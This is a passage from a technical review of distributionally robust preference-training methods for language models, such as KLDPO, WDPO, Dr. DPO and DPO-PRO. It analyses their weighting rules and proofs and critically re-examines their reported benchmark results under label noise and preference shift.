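At each step, KLDPO computes the DPO loss $\ell_i$ of every pair in the batch, weights the losses by the softmax of $\ell_i/\tau$, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Any KL adversary produces weights of this form.

Xu and colleagues also subtract the average loss inside the exponential, which doesn't affect the weights once they sum to one. Each GPU holds only a few pairs, so their software gathers the losses from all GPUs to average over the full batch of 128.

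For their larger models they set $\tau$ to 0.005 or 0.01. At 0.005, a loss gap of only 0.02 changes a weight about 55-fold. This looks extreme, but their Llama runs also used $\beta=0.01$, which squeezes the losses into a narrow range. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Near the start of training the loss is about $\log 2-\beta\Delta/2$, so the weight is proportional to

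$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\beta\Delta}{2\tau}\Big)=e^{-\Delta}\quad\text{for }\beta=0.01,\ \tau=0.005.$$

If training has doubled the odds on one pair and left another unchanged, KLDPO gives the first half the weight of the second. Plain DPO barely changes its weights in response. At $\Delta=4$, KLDPO has cut the weight by a factor of 55, while the weight in the DPO gradient has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49.

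The log-odds of a whole answer change easily, since a change of 4 over 300 tokens is about 0.013 per token. Suppose $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, which gives the losses a standard deviation of 0.01. If the losses are normally distributed, the hardest tenth of the pairs gets 76% of the weight at $\tau=0.005$, 39% at 0.01 and 14% at 0.05. At $\tau=0.005$, about 13 pairs in a batch of 128 would therefore provide most of the training signal.

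### WDPO: a penalty on sensitivity to the input

WDPO uses a Wasserstein set, in which the adversary moves the examples instead of reweighting them. Suppose it can shift the input $z_i$ of each example by a small vector, and that the root-mean-square length of these vectors is at most $\rho$. The loss on an example rises by roughly the product of the shift and the gradient $\nabla_z\ell_i$. The adversary does best to move every example along its own gradient, and furthest where the gradient is largest. The worst case is then approximately

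$$L_{\text{DPO}}+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla_z\ell_i\rVert^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues take this formula from an existing theorem, which covers radii that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. Training on it lowers the loss and makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input.

Tokens are whole numbers, so WDPO cannot differentiate with respect to them and instead takes the gradient with respect to their embeddings. A shifted embedding usually matches no real token, so a small change by the adversary need not resemble a rewording that a user might type. The labeller's choice has no gradient, so the penalty in the software does not account for users who choose the other answer, although the Wasserstein set in the theory includes them. Any protection the penalty gives against a preference shift is therefore indirect.

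Xu and colleagues' software also departs from the formula by dropping the square root and adding $\rho\lVert\nabla_z\ell_i\rVert^2$ to the loss of each pair, because gradients averaged over the few pairs on one GPU are noisy. They justify this as an upper bound, since $\sqrt a<a$ when $a>1$. But at the start of training the DPO gradient carries a factor of $\beta/2$, or 0.005 in the Llama runs, so the mean squared norm may well be below 1, where the bound fails. A sounder justification is that the squared penalty equals, to first order, the worst case for an adversary that is penalized $1/(4\rho)$ per unit of squared distance instead of being held to a fixed limit.

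WDPO also needs a second gradient computation at every step. Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their 8-billion-parameter model for this reason.

### Total-variation robustness over prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim at changes in the prompts and measure them by total variation. They apply the same idea to DPO, to reward models, and to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a language model against a reward model. For reward models and DPO, each step works as follows:

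1. Draw a batch of $n$ pairs and compute their losses.
2. Find the weights within total variation $\rho$ of equal weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible.
3. Take a gradient step with those weights.

They find the weights with a general-purpose solver, but the solution is simple. The adversary moves a total weight of $\rho$ from the easiest pairs to the hardest one. In a batch of ten with $\rho=0.2$, the two easiest pairs get no weight and the hardest gets 0.3. The hardest pair gets half of the weight at $\rho=0.4$ and all of it once $\rho$ reaches 0.9.

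In the data for DPO and reward models, each prompt comes with recorded answers and the choice made between them. If every prompt occurs once, reweighting prompts is the same as reweighting pairs, so the algorithm's protection against prompt shifts is no more specific than KLDPO's. In the PPO version, the current model generates a new answer to each prompt, and the algorithm puts weight on the prompts where reward minus the KL penalty is lowest.

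The experiments used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, trained on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The next table gives the DPO models' percentage scores on held-out Unified-Feedback data and two outside datasets, followed by the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of ranking a better answer above a worse one.

| $\rho$ | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH Alignment | DPO: MT Bench | Reward model: RewardBench |
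|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not robust) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 54.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 46.4 |

The reward models gain at best 0.6 points, about one standard error, and get much worse once $\rho$ reaches 0.4, where one pair receives at least 40% of every update. DPO tolerates far larger radii, but its largest gain, 3.6 points, is on data from the training collection, where the distribution has not changed, so protection against shift cannot explain it. Mandal and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work with little tuning, so a better-tuned DPO baseline might have narrowed the gap.

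They also stress large improvements on the reasoning part of RewardBench. With PPO at $\rho=0.1$, the reasoning score rose from 45.9 to 55.9 in a single run. The entire gain came from one of the seven subsets, which rose from 14.1 to 38.3, while the other six fell by one to seven points. Guessing would score 50 on that subset, far above the baseline of 14.1, so the robust run mostly reduced a strong bias towards the worse answer.

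### Tests on shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues test preference shifts by changing the reward. In their smallest experiment, a GPT-2 classifier scores text for five emotions, and a second GPT-2 model learns to continue the opening words of short texts. The reward is a mixture,

$$r=\alpha\cdot\text{anger}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{fear},$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ in training, so that the preference pairs mostly favour fearful text. The test then moves $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. DPO does best near the training mixture and declines steadily as anger counts for more, while KLDPO and WDPO stay nearly level and overtake it. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, repeated the experiment and also found a roughly linear decline for DPO, but only modest improvements from KLDPO and WDPO.

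The decline has to be linear because the trained model doesn't change during the test, and its score at each $\alpha$ is a weighted average of its mean anger and mean fear. A model with fear at 0.8 and anger at 0.1 would score 0.73 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.17 at $\alpha=0.9$. One with fear at 0.5 and anger at 0.4 would score 0.49 and 0.41. A level line means that the model's text is about equally angry and fearful, which could result from robust weighting or from weaker optimization for fear. Comparing the robust methods with DPO runs that stop earlier or use a larger $\beta$ would distinguish these explanations.

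The second experiment uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities. Xu and colleagues built preference pairs from two equally weighted qualities, trained for four epochs, and tested on five scores. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five in each of three such runs. One run trained on correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the five scores, so the robust methods beat DPO even on the qualities used in training. A method that gives up some average performance for a better worst case should normally do slightly worse than DPO on those qualities. The qualities also come from a single reward model, and some are closely related, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so the shift between them is probably milder than one between groups of people.

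Sahu and Wells trained Llama models on pairs ranked by ArmoRM and evaluated them on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons not used in training. A pair counts as a "win" if training increased the log-probability gap in favour of the answer that people chose.

| Training | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |

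The order is the same for both sizes, which is mildly encouraging, but the differences are about as large as the stated margins. The measure also does not assess the quality of the text the models write.

### Does KLDPO improve the model, or damage it less than DPO?

For the largest experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt in HelpSteer2, an open preference dataset, and paired the answer that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They then ran the trained models on the tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard:

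| Model | Training | IFEval | MATH | MUSR | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 1B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 1B | WDPO, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 3B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
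| 3B | WDPO, $\rho=0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 8B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 8B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

At 8 billion parameters, KLDPO raises scores for instruction following (IFEval) from 0.62 to 0.72–0.75 and for mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22–0.24. But it lowers scores on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over stories, from 0.44 to 0.34–0.36, which is no better than the 1-billion-parameter models. Most of that drop is in two of the three types of MUSR problem, tracking where objects are and allocating people to teams.

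These comparisons are all with DPO, and Xu and colleagues give no scores for the models before preference training, so their results don't directly show whether KLDPO made the models better. Several scores suggest that DPO made them worse. After DPO, the 8B model scores 0.03 on mathematics and both smaller models score 0.08, but the largest of three related models is unlikely to have been the weakest at mathematics before training. Scores also fall as DPO continues. The 8B model's instruction-following score drops from 0.62 to 0.53 between the second and fourth epochs, and the 1B model's mathematics score drops from 0.08 to 0.06 between the second and sixth. Most of KLDPO's advantage in mathematics, and probably much of its advantage in instruction following, therefore likely comes from doing less damage than DPO. For MUSR, it is unclear whether DPO helped or KLDPO hurt.

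The low $\beta$ is a plausible reason. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO keeps widening the gap between a pair's two answers long after the model has separated them. Even when the pair's log-odds have risen by 100, its weight in the gradient has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. The best and worst of ten answers often differ in some obvious way, and DPO can keep exaggerating that difference. KLDPO gives a pair almost no weight once its log-odds have risen a few units more than those of the other pairs, which spreads the changes more evenly. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$, stopped at the same distance from the starting model, would show whether optimizing for the worst case matters here or only limiting how far training pushes each pair.

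Leaderboard scores are indirect evidence about how preference training handles a change in users, because none of these tests involves people whose preferences differ from those in the training data.

### The statistical price

A worst case is harder to estimate from a sample than an average. Xu and colleagues analyse a simplified model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the prompt and answer. They prove that the parameters KLDPO or WDPO learns from $n$ pairs differ from those it would learn from unlimited data by an error of order at most $n^{-1/4}$. For plain DPO the bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many pairs for DPO and sixteen times as many for the robust methods.

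The slower rate comes from the method of proof. The robust loss on the sample differs from the true robust loss by about $n^{-1/2}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows roughly quadratically with the error in the parameters, so a loss error of that size allows a parameter error of about $n^{-1/4}$. The proof for plain DPO uses the gradient directly, which avoids taking this square root. Both rates are upper bounds on the error, so KLDPO may not actually learn more slowly.

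The constants in the bounds are too large for them to be useful for predicting anything about a real run. The bound on the squared error contains the factor $1/(\gamma\lambda)$, where $\gamma$ is the curvature of the DPO loss and $\lambda$ measures how well the data cover all the features. $\gamma$ is at most $\beta^2/4$ and $\lambda$ is at most $4/d$, so with $\beta=0.01$ and $d=1{,}000$ features, the factor is at least ten million. The bound for KLDPO also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

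Sahu and Wells improve the constants by changing the loss. They build on REBEL, an earlier method that needs a reward score for each answer instead of a bare choice. REBEL fits the change in log-odds to the difference in rewards by least squares:

$$\ell=\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

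where $\pi_t$ is the model before the update and $\eta$ a step size. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so $\gamma$ disappears from the bound. DRO-REBEL minimises the worst case of this loss over a Wasserstein set, a KL set, or a set based on the chi-squared divergence, which measures the squared change in each example's weight.

They also prove the faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$, for DRO-REBEL as well as for KLDPO and WDPO. The proof requires the radius to shrink as the data grow, at least as fast as $1/n$ for Wasserstein sets and $1/n^2$ for KL sets. With 10,000 pairs and normally distributed losses, such radii amount to the following:

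| KL radius | Chosen to give | Worst case above the average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n^2=10^{-8}$ | The fast rate | 0.00014 |
| $1/n=10^{-4}$ | Cover for sampling error | 0.014 |
| 0.15 | Cover for a rise in legal questions from 10% to 30% | 0.55 |

A radius of $10^{-8}$ makes the robust loss practically identical to the average loss, so the rate for ordinary training returns, as expected. Sahu and Wells acknowledge this. Such a radius is too small to include the distribution that produced the training data, and they call the conflict between achieving this rate and including that distribution a "no free lunch" principle. If the radius is large enough to include the distribution, their bound goes back to $n^{-1/4}$, and they conjecture that no better rate is possible.

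The simulation shows a conflict between covering sampling error and reducing parameter error quickly. It has 15 groups of users with known shares and a chi-squared adversary that reweights the groups. When the radii were set to cover sampling error 50%, 90% or 95% of the time, coverage matched the target and parameter error shrank at about $n^{-1/4}$. With a radius proportional to $1/n^2$, the error shrank at nearly $n^{-1/2}$, but coverage soon collapsed.

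The robust REBEL variants did better than KLDPO in the human comparison test. The chi-squared version won on 77.3% of pairs with the 1B model and 78.0% with the 8B model, compared with 73.8% and 75.0% for standard REBEL. REBEL's lead over DPO reflects extra information as well as a different loss, because REBEL learns from the size of each reward difference.

### Choosing a radius without data from the target users

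Most of the theory sets the radius by sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows even though the difference between one population and another does not. In the simulation, the radius for 90% coverage with 16,000 examples is about 0.0013. If the 15 groups were equally large, that radius would allow one group to grow from 6.7% of the data to 7.6%. This is a sensible minimum, but it offers almost no protection if a product launches in a new country.

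In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) leave the choice of radius to experts or users, with sampling error as one possible guide. Their ambiguity set is better suited to a change in taste, because it contains preference probabilities instead of data distributions. For each pair of answers, the adversary can change the share of people who prefer the first, but the radius limits the total KL divergence between old and new shares across all pairs. Turning a 55% majority into an even split uses 0.005 of that total, while doing the same to a 90% majority uses 0.51, about a hundred times as much. A developer can therefore set the radius by asking how large a majority the new users might plausibly overturn. In small artificial games, the robust policy had a better worst case than its non-robust counterpart on every prompt, but the test used the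 same radius as the training.

KLDPO's radius can be interpreted in a similar way. A population that consists of some fraction $f$ of the training pairs, equally weighted, lies at a KL divergence of $\log(1/f)$ from the full dataset. A radius of 1.6 is therefore enough if future users resemble any fifth of the training data, and 0.15 is enough if they resemble any 86% of it. KLDPO fixes $\tau$ instead of the radius, but a developer can find the implied radius for each batch by computing the KL divergence of KLDPO's weights from equal weights. In the earlier example with $\tau=0.005$ and losses that vary by 0.01, the divergence is about 2, which is enough to cover any population that resembles 14% of the data and is more protection than most developers would deliberately choose.

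Past shifts are probably the best guide to choosing a radius. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists differences between annotators, biased selection and drift over time as causes of preference shift. A developer can imitate each of these by holding out some of the annotators, one source of prompts or the most recent months, training on the rest with several radii, and keeping the radius that does best on the held-out data. This assumes that the next shift will resemble earlier ones, but it still seems safer than copying a value from published experiments. In Mandal and colleagues' results, the best radius ranges from 0.1 for PPO on HHH Alignment to 1.0 for DPO on Unified-Feedback, and in each case it can be identified only from the test scores.

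## Should training emphasise or discount the preference pairs a model finds hard?

A preference pair has a high loss when the model ranks its two answers the opposite way from the labeller. The model should learn more from such a pair if the labeller belongs to a group that the data under-represent, and less if the labeller made a mistake, but the loss can be the same in both cases. KLDPO gives high-loss pairs more weight and Dr. DPO (Wu, Xie and colleagues) gives them less, although the papers that introduced them describe both methods as distributionally robust.

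### One formula with the sign changed

Let $\ell_i$ be the DPO loss of pair $i$ and $\tau$ the temperature. The two methods use these weights and losses:

$$\text{emphasise: } q_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau},\quad L=\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big),$$

$$\text{discount: } q_i\propto e^{-\ell_i/\tau},\quad L=-\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\tau}\Big).$$

For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, at a temperature of 1, they give:

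| Rule | Weight on the easy pair (0.1) | Weight on the hard pair (1.0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasise hard pairs | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Discount hard pairs | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The discounting rule follows from how Wu, Xie and colleagues set up their problem. They work with the log-likelihood of each label, $h=\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the pair's DPO margin. This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. They then look for the distribution $Q$ within a KL radius of the data that maximises the expected log-likelihood:

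$$\max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[h]=-\min_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

Maximising log-likelihood is the same as minimising loss, so $Q$ is the nearby distribution on which the model does best. Replacing $\ell$ with $-\ell$ in the derivation of the log-sum-exp loss gives the discounting formula.

Wu, Xie and colleagues nevertheless call this distribution a worst case. Their example has two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the first pair, and the weighted total rises from −1.1 to −0.2. A higher log-likelihood means a lower loss, so the reweighting reduces the loss, whereas a worst-case distribution would increase it.

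The sign also matters for Dr. DPO's guarantee. The theorem states that the loss on an ideal, correctly labelled distribution within the radius is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling error. But the proof treats the expected log-likelihood as if it were a loss and drops the minus sign from the Dr. DPO formula. With the sign restored, the Dr. DPO loss (less a constant that depends on the radius) is a lower bound on the loss on the ideal distribution, so it doesn't guarantee how well the model will do.

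Training on a best case can still be sensible, since giving outliers less weight is a standard way to handle bad data. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reweighting and describes it more accurately, as favouring pairs that the current model already satisfies.

### How much can one hard pair matter?

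Plain DPO already gives more weight to pairs the model misranks. If the model assigns probability $\nu=\sigma(m)$ to a pair's label, that pair's gradient weight is proportional to $1-\nu$. Emphasising hard pairs multiplies this weight by $\nu^{-1/\tau}$, and discounting them multiplies it by $\nu^{1/\tau}$. The table gives the weight at $\tau=1$, relative to a pair on which the model is undecided ($\nu=1/2$).

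| Probability the model gives to the label | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasise hard pairs | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| DPO | 0.20 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Discount hard pairs | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

DPO gives no pair more than twice the weight of one the model is undecided about. Emphasising hard pairs removes this limit, so a single confidently misranked pair can dominate a batch. Discounting hard pairs makes the model learn most from pairs it is unsure about and almost nothing from those it gets badly wrong.

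At the start of training, the model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so Dr. DPO weights all pairs equally. It can discount a wrong label only after the model has learned the right pattern from other pairs. This works if the errors are random. If most labels for some type of question are wrong in the same direction, the model learns the error and Dr. DPO then discounts the correct labels.

### Is ordinary DPO already distributionally robust?

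Wu, Xie and colleagues also claim that plain DPO is implicitly a form of DRO, and that this protects it against low-quality answers in the SFT data. They start from the reinforcement learning problem behind DPO, written with a radius instead of a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\eta.$$

This maximisation finds the most favourable distribution, because $r$ is a reward. There is also no adversary to withstand, because $\pi$ is the language model the developer is training. The objective still resembles the inner maximisation of a DRO problem, with the reference model at the centre of the ambiguity set.

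In an appendix, Wu, Xie and colleagues take the missing minimisation from the step that fits the reward model. But that step minimises the error in predicting labels, while reinforcement learning maximises reward, and a min-max problem must minimise and maximise the same quantity. DPO substitutes the solution of the reinforcement learning problem into the label-prediction loss, which is then only minimised.

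The KL penalty does contain a worst case of another kind, over rewards. A standard identity gives

$$-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\Big\{\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta(y)]\Big\}.$$

Here an adversary lowers the reward of each answer by $\Delta(y)$ and incurs a larger penalty for lowering it on answers the reference model often writes. The penalised problem therefore guards against a reward model that overrates unusual answers, but not against wrong labels in the data from which DPO infers the reward.

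Only the shared algebra remains of the claim: $\beta$ plays the role of the temperature, and a larger radius means a smaller $\beta$. The experiments still support the practical advice that Wu, Xie and colleagues draw from it. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write film reviews, and when all the data was low-quality, $\beta=0.01$ did better than $\beta=0.1$. On dialogue data, the best $\beta$ fell as they replaced more of the good answers in the SFT stage with rejected ones. A simpler explanation for these results is that a small $\beta$ lets the model move further from a poor reference.

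### Assuming a known error rate

Two older methods assume that each label is wrong with the same known probability $\epsilon$. One of them, Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO, 2023), trains the model to prefer the labelled winner with probability $1-\epsilon$ instead of 1. Its loss is $\ell(m)+\epsilon m$, where $\ell(m)$ is the DPO loss at margin $m$, so it has the same margin penalty as training that guards against a preference shift.

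Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's rDPO, from 2024, uses the combination whose average over random flips equals the loss on correct labels:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m)-\epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,m.$$

Simplifying with $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$ shows that the same assumption can lead to opposite corrections. cDPO penalises wide margins, while rDPO rewards them because random flips make preferences look weaker than they are. The drawback of rewarding them is that the rDPO loss on a single pair can fall without limit as the margin grows.

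The differences are clearest when many pairs pose the same choice but their labels disagree. Suppose the model gives all these pairs the same margin, and either 60% or 90% of the labels favour answer A. The table shows the preference for A that minimises each loss.

| Rule | 60% of labels favour A | 90% of labels favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasise hard pairs, $\tau=1$ | 55% | 75% |
| cDPO, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 58% | 82% |
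| DPO | 60% | 90% |
| rDPO, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 63% | 100% |
| Discount hard pairs, $\tau=1$ | 100% | 100% |

At $\tau=1$, the discounting loss is the negative log of the average probability that the model gives to the labels. That average is highest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1, however narrow the majority. If the majority is 60% and the other 40% of labels are mistakes, this is the right result, and every other rule except a correctly set rDPO gives that choice too little probability. If the 40% instead come from people with different tastes, Dr. DPO trains the model to ignore the preferences of two users in five. Real training runs stop well before these optima, but they move towards them.

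### What Dr. DPO achieved

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023, and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. Wu, Xie and colleagues reversed a random share of the training labels. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer. Win rate is how often GPT-4 chooses the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer.

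| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every noise level. Its lead over DPO grows from 2.6 points with no labels flipped to 3.6 points with 40% flipped, so most of the advantage exists without added noise. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the dataset. That is plausible, since rDPO also did better on this data when its inventors assumed a 10% error rate. Another likely reason is that Dr. DPO, at its default temperature of 1, maximises the average probability of the labels, which is close to a smooth version of the accuracy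 being measured.

The win rates are harder to believe. With 40% of its labels reversed, Dr. DPO wins 61.65% of comparisons, five points more than with the original labels. Corrupting the data should not improve the answers, and the same model's accuracy fell by more than seven points. The win rate also rises when answers are sampled at a temperature of 0.7, from 53.62% to 56.71%. Random flips may slow training, since Wu, Xie and colleagues found in their film-review experiment that DPO moved away from its reference model more slowly as they flipped more labels. GPT-4 may prefer the less heavily trained model, in which case the win rate does not measure resistance to wrong labels.

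Later comparisons by other researchers show smaller gains or none. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with about 3.8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. With no added noise, a GPT-4o-mini judge gave Dr. DPO a win rate of 44.85% and DPO 43.77%. With 30% noise, the rates were 38.84% and 36.19%. With 60% noise, DPO did better, at 26.97% against 25.51% for Dr. DPO. The theory predicts this reversal, because most labels are wrong at 60% noise and Dr. DPO follows the majority.

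Jian and Yang tested both methods on emotional text with changes in groups, prompts and preferences. For Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO's accuracy on the worst-served group was 2.6 to 5.2 points below DPO's in all five settings. Its average accuracy was also lower by similar amounts, so this looks like a general loss of quality rather than specific harm to minorities. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the worst-group results were mixed.

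Jian and Yang also tested two kinds of deliberate label corruption. When they flipped labels at random, rDPO did best, as expected, since it assumes random flips. When they flipped the pairs with the clearest differences in quality, Dr. DPO did well at low corruption rates, but their own three-level method, TPO, overtook it at higher ones. This is consistent with Dr. DPO needing a mostly correct dataset, because it can detect a reversed label only while the model still learns the right pattern from the other pairs.

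### Placing the uncertainty in each label

KLDPO and Dr. DPO both infer something about a label from the model's own loss. DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, instead starts from evidence about the label itself. For each pair it needs a soft label $q$, the estimated probability that a judge prefers the first answer, which a developer can get by averaging several votes. An adversary may then choose any probability $p$ that satisfies

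$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the adversary moves as far as it can against whichever answer the model favours. If the model favours the first answer, the worst case is

$$\hat p=\max\big(0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big),$$

and if it favours the second, the adversary adds the square root instead, up to a maximum of 1. Apart from these limits, the robust loss is

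$$q\,\ell(m)+(1-q)\,\ell(-m)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

This is DPO on soft labels with a penalty on confidence. The penalty is largest when the votes are split evenly and disappears when they are unanimous. At a radius of $\rho=0.1$, a 90% majority becomes a learned preference of about 80%, and any majority below about 65% becomes no preference. Developers can use figures like these to interpret the radius. Kim and colleagues compute the penalty exactly with almost no extra computation, while KLDPO has to estimate its weights from a batch.

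If each pair has only one yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$ in that case, but the penalty is then the same for every pair, much as in cDPO.

In their UltraFeedback experiment, Kim and colleagues took soft labels from a reward model and simulated noise by blending each label with its opposite. The first three columns below give win rates according to that reward model, and the last three according to GPT-4o-mini.

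| Method | Reward model, no noise | Reward model, 30% | Reward model, 60% | GPT judge, no noise | GPT judge, 30% | GPT judge, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

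Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but in their table DPO and Dr. DPO both score higher at 30% noise. DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is at 60% noise, where most labels are reversed, so a method that learns less from them should do better. The model's scores before preference training would show whether any of the methods helped at that noise level.

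The gain with no noise needs a different explanation. An earlier paper on the method, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), points out that the evaluation measures only reward, while DPO trains for both reward and closeness to the reference model. A method can therefore do worse on its training objective and still earn more reward.

The simulation also suits DPO-PRO unusually well, because blending pulls each soft label towards an even split, which is the signal the penalty relies on. A consistently wrong judge would instead produce a confident soft label, which DPO-PRO would treat as reliable.

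Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a task from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a few live calls each week, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote formulas for prioritising mothers. A GPT model compared the outcomes ten times per pair to produce the soft labels. With no added noise, the win rates were 55.0% for DPO, 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With 30% noise, they were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9% respectively. As in the Pythia experiment, both robust methods appear to improve greatly when the labels get worse, which casts doubt on the measurement.

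### When the label is a ranking

Some datasets rank several answers to a prompt, and a ranking can be wrong in more ways than a pair can. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. The loss $\ell_{\text{PL}}$ is the negative log-probability of the observed ranking.

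Their adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the probability from the observed ranking $s$ to any other, which gives

$$L=(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(s)+\rho\max_{s'}\ell_{\text{PL}}(s').$$

The worst ranking puts the answers in reverse order of the model's scores. Sorting the answers is therefore enough to find it, without checking all 24 possible rankings of four answers or 3.6 million of ten. For three answers with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the loss is 0.72 if the labeller agrees with the model's order and 3.72 if the labeller reverses it. With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss when the labeller agrees is $0.95\times0.72+0.05\times3.72=0.87$.

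With two answers, this becomes the DPO loss plus $\rho m$ whenever the margin is positive, which is the penalty Jian and Yang derive. The penalty reduces the push on pairs the model ranks correctly and leaves the push on misranked pairs unchanged. Hard pairs therefore count for relatively more than under DPO, as in any true worst case, but no pair's push exceeds its DPO value, so a wrongly labelled pair can't dominate a batch as it can under KLDPO.

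Wu, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's lists of four answers and measured the rank correlation between the models' scores and uncorrupted test rankings. In the harshest setting, they moved a lower-ranked answer to first place in every training list.

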